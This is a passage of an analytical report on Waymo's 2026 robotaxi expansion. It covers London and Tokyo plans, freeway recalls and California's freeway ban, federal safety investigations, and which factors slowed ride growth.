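The committee feared that robotaxis would delay buses and block busy junctions. It had heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected maneuvers. Wolmar, a longtime skeptic of the technology, described overtaking a test car stuck in a one-way street because it could not determine whether a car that was parking was in its way. He did not name the company, and one incident is not enough to judge how often this happens. But a stopped car causes more trouble on a single-lane street than on a wide American road.

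The committee also wanted TfL to make companies monitor the miles they drive without passengers. Waymo's record in California, where nearly half its summer miles were empty, supports that recommendation. If the share were similar in London, Waymo's cars would drive almost one empty mile for every mile with a passenger. The effect on congestion would depend on whether those passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, a train or a taxi, which also drives some empty miles.

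#### Wheelchair access

The committee reported that the cars being tested in London could not carry a passenger seated in a wheelchair. A driverless car also has nobody aboard to help an older or disabled person get in. Waymo says blind and partially sighted passengers can make the car play a melody or sound its horn, and the app gives them step-by-step directions to it, but these features do not help someone who needs a ramp.

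A service without wheelchair access could still get a permit, because the Act doesn't require every car to take a wheelchair. Permit holders must report on what they do for older and disabled passengers. TfL could set a higher standard in its guidance and refuse services that don't meet it.

#### Drivers' jobs

Private hire drivers told the committee that they were desperately worried about their livelihoods. The committee asked for a "fair transition", including retraining and help finding other work.

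The government emphasizes the jobs the technology could create. Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, predicted 38,000 by the middle of the next decade, according to Wolmar, who objected that this seemed at odds with the thousands of driving jobs that would disappear. Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, said in a written answer that there was no real evidence yet of how automated services would affect taxi use in London (Highways News' *London's mayor says he'll minimise driverless effect on taxi trade*). A pilot with a hundred or so cars would probably replace few drivers, and drivers are more concerned about what happens if it succeeds.

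Londoners were also skeptical. In a June survey of 1,053 residents by the polling company YouGov, 42% opposed introducing robotaxis and 29% supported it. London Assembly (2026) quoted Russell as calling the strength of the opposition "concerning" and asking the government and TfL to take it seriously.

### Who should control the number of cars?

The committee recommended that TfL take over issuing and withdrawing permits when the full Act comes into force, and that it be able to limit fleet sizes. Khan also wanted more power for TfL. According to EconoTimes, the Guardian reported on 1 November that he was lobbying the government and had raised the possibility of a cap on numbers. His reasons were congestion, air quality and the livelihoods of taxi and private hire drivers. He gave no figure or timetable.

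Under the pilot scheme, TfL already has some influence over fleet size. It may consider how many cars a company proposes, so it could refuse a service it thought too large or persuade the company to ask for fewer cars before the formal request. But TfL does not issue permits and cannot attach conditions to them. Calderato told the committee that TfL would have "no further ongoing role" once the cars were on the street. If a company wanted to expand later, or if several services together caused congestion, TfL would have to rely on the DVSA to act.

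In a June letter defending this arrangement for the government, Connick wrote that a national agency would apply the same safety standards everywhere and that existing taxi licenses were a poor fit for vehicles with no driver. The government had "no plans to change these roles" but would keep them under review as services grew. The letter came before the committee's report and from a government more eager for a quick start. Wright thought Burnham, who favors giving more power to cities and regions, might be more receptive.

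Waymo had meanwhile taken a conciliatory tone. In its September document *Vision for London*, which Wright quotes, it said it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent". TfL can end an application with a single refusal, so Waymo has a strong reason to negotiate over numbers now, even though no formal cap exists.

### Could Waymo still open in London in 2026?

By early December, Waymo was very unlikely to open a driverless service to the public in London before the end of the year. TfL would have six weeks to reply once the DVSA asked for its consent, so a request in the first week of December would give it until mid-January. For the six weeks to end within the year, the DVSA would have had to ask by about 19 November. TfL could reply sooner, but it had shown no sign of wanting to hurry, and the Vehicle Certification Agency would still have to list the car.

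Waymo also had more testing to do. Its September launches in the United States came eight to ten weeks after it announced driverless testing. To launch in London by 31 December at that pace, it would have had to announce driverless testing there by early November. Wolmar's account suggests that its test cars still had safety drivers in the second half of October.

London politicians were still debating how to use self-driving vehicles. On 3 December the London Assembly called on the Mayor and TfL to study how the vehicles could serve public transport (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). A launch in 2027 is more plausible, though it would need TfL's consent under the pilot scheme. If Waymo waits for the full Act, it could face different rules, especially if the government gives TfL the powers that Khan and the committee want.

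### What was happening in Tokyo?

Waymo named Tokyo alongside London in its February announcement but planned a later start there. On 15 September it said it aimed to open a driverless service in Tokyo in 2027 with Nihon Kotsu, Japan's largest taxi operator, and GO, a Japanese company that runs a taxi-hailing app.

The three companies agreed to work together in December 2024. They have tested on public roads in seven of Tokyo's wards since April 2025, and Nihon Kotsu drivers were still in the cars in September 2026, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*.

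*Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (青山, 2026) describes how Waymo, Nihon Kotsu and GO will divide the work. Waymo will supply the driving technology and the systems that manage the cars. Nihon Kotsu will handle daily operations, run the depots and help customers. GO will design the ride service and work with local taxi operators. Passengers will be able to book through GO's app or Waymo's. The fleet will start small and grow to about 100 cars across the main parts of central Tokyo.

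The service needs approval from both national and local regulators, and the companies must finish testing the technology and their joint operation. The cars will run at Level 4, meaning they can drive without a person aboard under specified conditions, such as within a set area. As in London, the start date depends partly on officials. But Waymo has involved a local taxi company from the beginning, which may make it easier to deal with regulators and with drivers who fear for their jobs.

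Even a full fleet of 100 cars would add little to Waymo's business. If each car gave 19 rides a day, the February average in the United States, the fleet would provide about 13,000 rides a week.

Waymo was also preparing a second Japanese service. According to News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*, Toyota plans to start operating driverless taxis with Waymo in 2027, but the companies had not chosen a location by the end of October.

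Waymo plans to make Munich its first German city, with service starting in 2027 (Holt, 2026, *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*). It is not known to have announced a service in Berlin.

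## What slowed the expansion?

Waymo fell behind its ride target mainly because its fleet grew too slowly. Software faults also took its cars off freeways twice in 2026, but those interruptions contributed much less to the shortfall.

| Problem | Where it affected service | How long | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars might not stop for flooded lanes | All markets | From April | Stricter weather limits and new maps, with a permanent fix still in development in May |
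| Cars entered freeway construction zones | All freeway markets | 19 May to late July | New software and better information about closures |
| Cars entered closed freeway lanes and one tried to pass police | All freeway markets | From 11 November in California and soon afterward elsewhere | Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of November |
| Storms | Bay Area | Briefly in November | Service resumed |

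### Flooded roads and the first freeway pause

In April Waymo had to limit where its cars could drive in bad weather. On faster roads, the cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to the recall report Waymo sent NHTSA in May. By 20 April the company had updated its maps and tightened the weather limits for every affected car, as NHTSA noted in its reply.

The first freeway problems came the same month. Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public only since November 2025. On 11 April, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and five more such incidents followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction.

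According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the cars entered construction zones because the software sometimes did not recognize them and sometimes gave priority to avoiding another hazard. A passenger quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) wrote that their car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police.

The company restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. This kind of recall is a software update, so the cars can keep working on other roads. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo updated every car capable of driverless operation. The new version was better at recognizing construction zones, gave more weight to avoiding them and slowed the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

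Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the first returning passenger rides on 29 July. Waymo probably spent the weeks in between testing the new software without public passengers. For riders, the pause lasted about ten weeks.

### Why did California bar Waymo from its freeways?

The June update did not solve the problem. Rivers reported that Waymo cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that construction crews had closed with cones.

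Those were almost certainly the three cars that entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Rivers reports that the next day another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) dates the two events to 5 and 6 November. The later dates are more likely, because they match the recall notice and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which placed both events in the week of the state's order.

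California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where driverless cars may operate in the state. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active work zones, even after Waymo made changes following the May incidents.

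The California DMV's order bars driverless rides and testing on every freeway in the state. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reported that Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists. The DMV set no end date. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond properly to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

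Although the order applied only in California, Waymo soon stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In September, about 3,100 of Waymo's roughly 3,700 cars were in those five areas, so the pause affected the markets where it did most of its business.

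Waymo replied that the US 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It said it had restricted freeway rides elsewhere while it reviewed how its cars performed there, and that it was working with the DMV to resume them.

As of early December, the DMV is not known to have lifted the order, and Waymo is not known to have resumed freeway rides anywhere. If this pause lasts as long as the first, freeway rides will resume in late January 2027. It could easily last longer, because Waymo has to convince a regulator that has already seen one fix fail.

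### What did the November recalls change?

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November and announced them the next day. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

The closed-lane recall covers the eight incidents in October and early November and the three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. By the end of November, the recall's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, which Waymo was already doing.

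The other recall concerns how the cars respond to police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. A car would stop when an officer signaled but might not stay stopped, so it could enter an intersection without permission, 界面新闻 reported. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

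Waymo finished that update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. 界面新闻 gives an earlier date, 17 September, for the software version that fixed the fault. Both dates can be right if Waymo released the new version in September and took until November to install it on every car.

A company spokesperson called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". That is a fair description of the hand-signal recall, since Waymo had fixed the fault before filing. It fits the closed-lane recall less well, because Waymo had already tried to fix that problem in June and again on 6 November.

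Neither recall took cars off ordinary streets, so they cost Waymo few rides beyond those it had already lost to the freeway pause.

### Storms in the Bay Area

Storms briefly closed Waymo's Bay Area service in November, and FutureSearch gave this as one reason for limiting its ride forecast. Waymo had about 1,200 cars in the area in September. If each gave 24 rides a day, the California average that month, a full day's closure would mean about 29,000 fewer rides, or roughly 5% of Waymo's national total for the week.

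A weather closure could affect whether Waymo meets its target if it were close to a million rides in the last week of December, but it has no lasting effect on growth because the cars can work normally once the weather improves. The stricter limits Waymo adopted in April may make such closures more common in cities with heavy rain.

### How much do freeways matter to ride numbers?

Freeways save the most time on long trips. A 12-mile trip across a city takes 36 minutes at an average of 20 miles an hour on ordinary streets. If the car can drive nine of those miles on a freeway at 50 miles an hour, the trip takes about 20 minutes, so the car is free for its next passenger 16 minutes sooner.

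eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that before Waymo offered freeway rides, people in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained that its cars took much longer than ordinary taxis to cross the city. Those passengers can easily choose Uber or Lyft instead. Airport passengers have even more reason to switch, since their trips are often long and they have a flight to catch. US 101, where the three cars entered the construction closure, is the main road between San Francisco and its airport.

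Most of Waymo's trips are short. The average ride in California was about four miles in the spring and summer, and many rides of that length would not use a freeway anyway. When Waymo loses a long trip, the car can give a short one instead if somebody nearby wants one. A freeway pause should therefore reduce fares and passenger miles more than it reduces the number of rides.

California's summer figures give a rough idea of how many rides Waymo loses when it pauses freeway service. In June, with no public freeway service, Waymo gave 5% fewer rides a week than in April. In July and August, it gave 13% fewer, though the pause probably caused only part of that larger drop.

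A loss of 5% to 13% of Waymo's estimated national total in September would be about 30,000 to 80,000 rides a week. Waymo was then 370,000 to 460,000 weekly rides short of one million, so even the largest loss in that range would account for only about a fifth of the gap.

The first pause may also have reduced Waymo's growth. But growth in California was already slowing in the first quarter, when freeways were open, so the pause cannot have started the slowdown.

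### What were federal regulators investigating?

Waymo was also under federal investigation throughout 2026. As of early December, none of the investigations is known to have stopped it from opening a city or adding cars.

#### Stopped school buses

American drivers normally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to stay stopped for a bus, according to Michigan Public (2025).

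Waymo issued a recall that December. The company told NHTSA that its cars would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus and then drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo had finished installing new software the month before.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a new inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 school bus safety violations, and Atlanta's public schools another six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

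Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is some evidence that its cars improved, but the period includes the summer vacation, when far fewer school buses run. A car can also pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the update was adequate.

#### The child in Santa Monica

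In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board both opened investigations. Neither was known to have reported its conclusions by early December.

Waymo said the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle and its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under six before the impact. It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. If that estimate is right, the car reduced the harm once the child appeared. Investigators can also ask whether the car should have been driving more slowly outside a school.

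#### Emergency vehicles

The head of NHTSA said on 8 July that self-driving car companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The warning was to the whole industry, so it does not show how often Waymo was responsible.

But Waymo had some of the same problems. Its June update improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones, and in November one of its cars tried to pass a police traffic break. The DMV has since made responding properly to emergency vehicles a condition for lifting the freeway ban.

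### Did growth make Waymo's cars less safe?

Waymo says its cars crash much less often than human drivers and that this has remained true as the service has grown. Its headline figure compares crashes per mile:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate ÷ the human crash rate)

Waymo's crash rate includes all crashes of a given severity that happen while its cars are driving with nobody at the wheel, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo calculates the human rate from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the same areas. It adjusts that rate to match the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. For injury crashes of all severities combined, it also adjusts for crashes that people don't report to the police.

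In February, Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over 127 million miles. In June, when the company had driven more than 170 million miles, TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reported a 13-fold reduction, or about 92%. Waymo's latest known figure is a 95% reduction, published in September and repeated by Rivers on 30 November.

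The change from 90% to 95% may overstate Waymo's improvement. Each figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles so far, so old crashes stay in the total. If the human crash rate used for comparison stayed the same, Waymo would have had to roughly double its mileage with almost no new serious crashes to reach 95%. That is possible, but the human rate may also have risen as Waymo entered new cities.

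#### What are the main criticisms?

Critics can object that Waymo makes the comparison itself and has a strong commercial interest in the result. Outsiders can check part of the comparison, because the company must report crashes to NHTSA and publishes the data behind its figures. But they rely more on Waymo's judgment for the human crash rate, which requires many adjustments.

The human rate also includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says its cars make roads safer by preventing "crashes that result from human impairment, distraction, or error." That is a reasonable reply if the question is whether replacing ordinary drivers reduces injuries, but it does not show that the car meets a tougher standard, such as the "competent and careful" driver in the British rules.

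Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles for anyone to conclude much about deaths. American roads have a little over one death for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in one or two fatal crashes over 127 million miles, so one crash more or less could change the result completely.

Freeways also make the comparison harder. Waymo developed its method for ordinary streets, where it had driven nearly all its passenger miles. A low crash rate on those streets is weak evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones at freeway speed.

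The most important limitation for judging Waymo's expansion is that the comparison counts only crashes. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a crash, so they would not affect the 95% figure. Neither would a car passing a school bus without hitting anybody. These failures can still be dangerous, and they led regulators to act.

#### What do California's collision figures add?

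California requires Waymo to report every collision, however minor. Those reports also fell, from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third.

| California | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 291 | 201 | −31% |
| Per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 | −42% |
| Per million rides | 69 | 49 | −29% |

The rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the CPUC has published data in this format, according to Hubbard. Collisions also fell per ride, so empty driving does not explain all of the improvement. However, one quarter does not establish a trend, and the CPUC data do not distinguish minor collisions from serious ones. They also can't be compared directly with human crash rates, since people rarely report minor contact.

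On this evidence, Waymo's cars did not crash more often as the company grew. Its claim is weaker for rare situations that need special handling, where the same kinds of mistakes continued after Waymo tried to correct them. If the rate of these mistakes stays the same, doubling the fleet doubles the number of incidents, and each one gives regulators another reason to step in.

### Which cause mattered most?

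A shortage of cars slowed the expansion the most. Waymo needed about 7,500 cars to give one million rides a week at February's average number of rides per car, and it had 4,488 in November. Another 3,000 cars would have added about 400,000 rides a week at that rate, enough to close most or all of the gap.

| Cause | Estimated rides lost per week | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cars | Up to 400,000 | Whether more cars would have found enough riders |
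| No freeway rides | 30,000 to 80,000 | How much of the summer decline came from the pause |
| Cars carrying passengers for a smaller share of their miles | About 40,000 in California in the third quarter | How much empty driving was preparation for new areas |
| No permission to open in Washington | About 13,000 with 100 cars | How many cars Waymo would have sent there |

These estimates overlap, so they can't be added together. The freeway pause, for example, was probably one reason Waymo's cars spent more of the summer empty.

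Weak demand is the most serious alternative explanation. If passengers had been aboard for the same share of California miles in the third quarter as in the second, and trips had been the same length, Waymo would have given about 13% more rides. Waymo evidently had some spare capacity, so another 3,000 cars might have added considerably fewer than 400,000 rides.

But weak demand is a less likely reason the fleet stayed so small than delays in getting new vehicles ready for service. In October Waymo reportedly still wanted 8,000 cars by the end of the year, and it had just borrowed $5 billion. It had also planned to import 5,100 Zeekr vans by then, although only a few hundred seem to have been in service by November. Waymo would be unlikely to make those plans if it had deliberately stopped adding cars for lack of riders.

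Technical faults had a smaller direct effect. Their indirect effect may have been larger if Waymo held back new cars while it fixed the software, but no public evidence shows that it did. The fleet kept growing between April and November, including during the first freeway pause.

Regulation limited the number of cities more than the number of rides. It kept Waymo out of Washington, New York and London, but as small new markets, they would have added few rides. The DMV's order came too late to explain why Waymo's published ride figure had barely changed since March. The DMV issued the order because of a software fault that Waymo had failed to fix.
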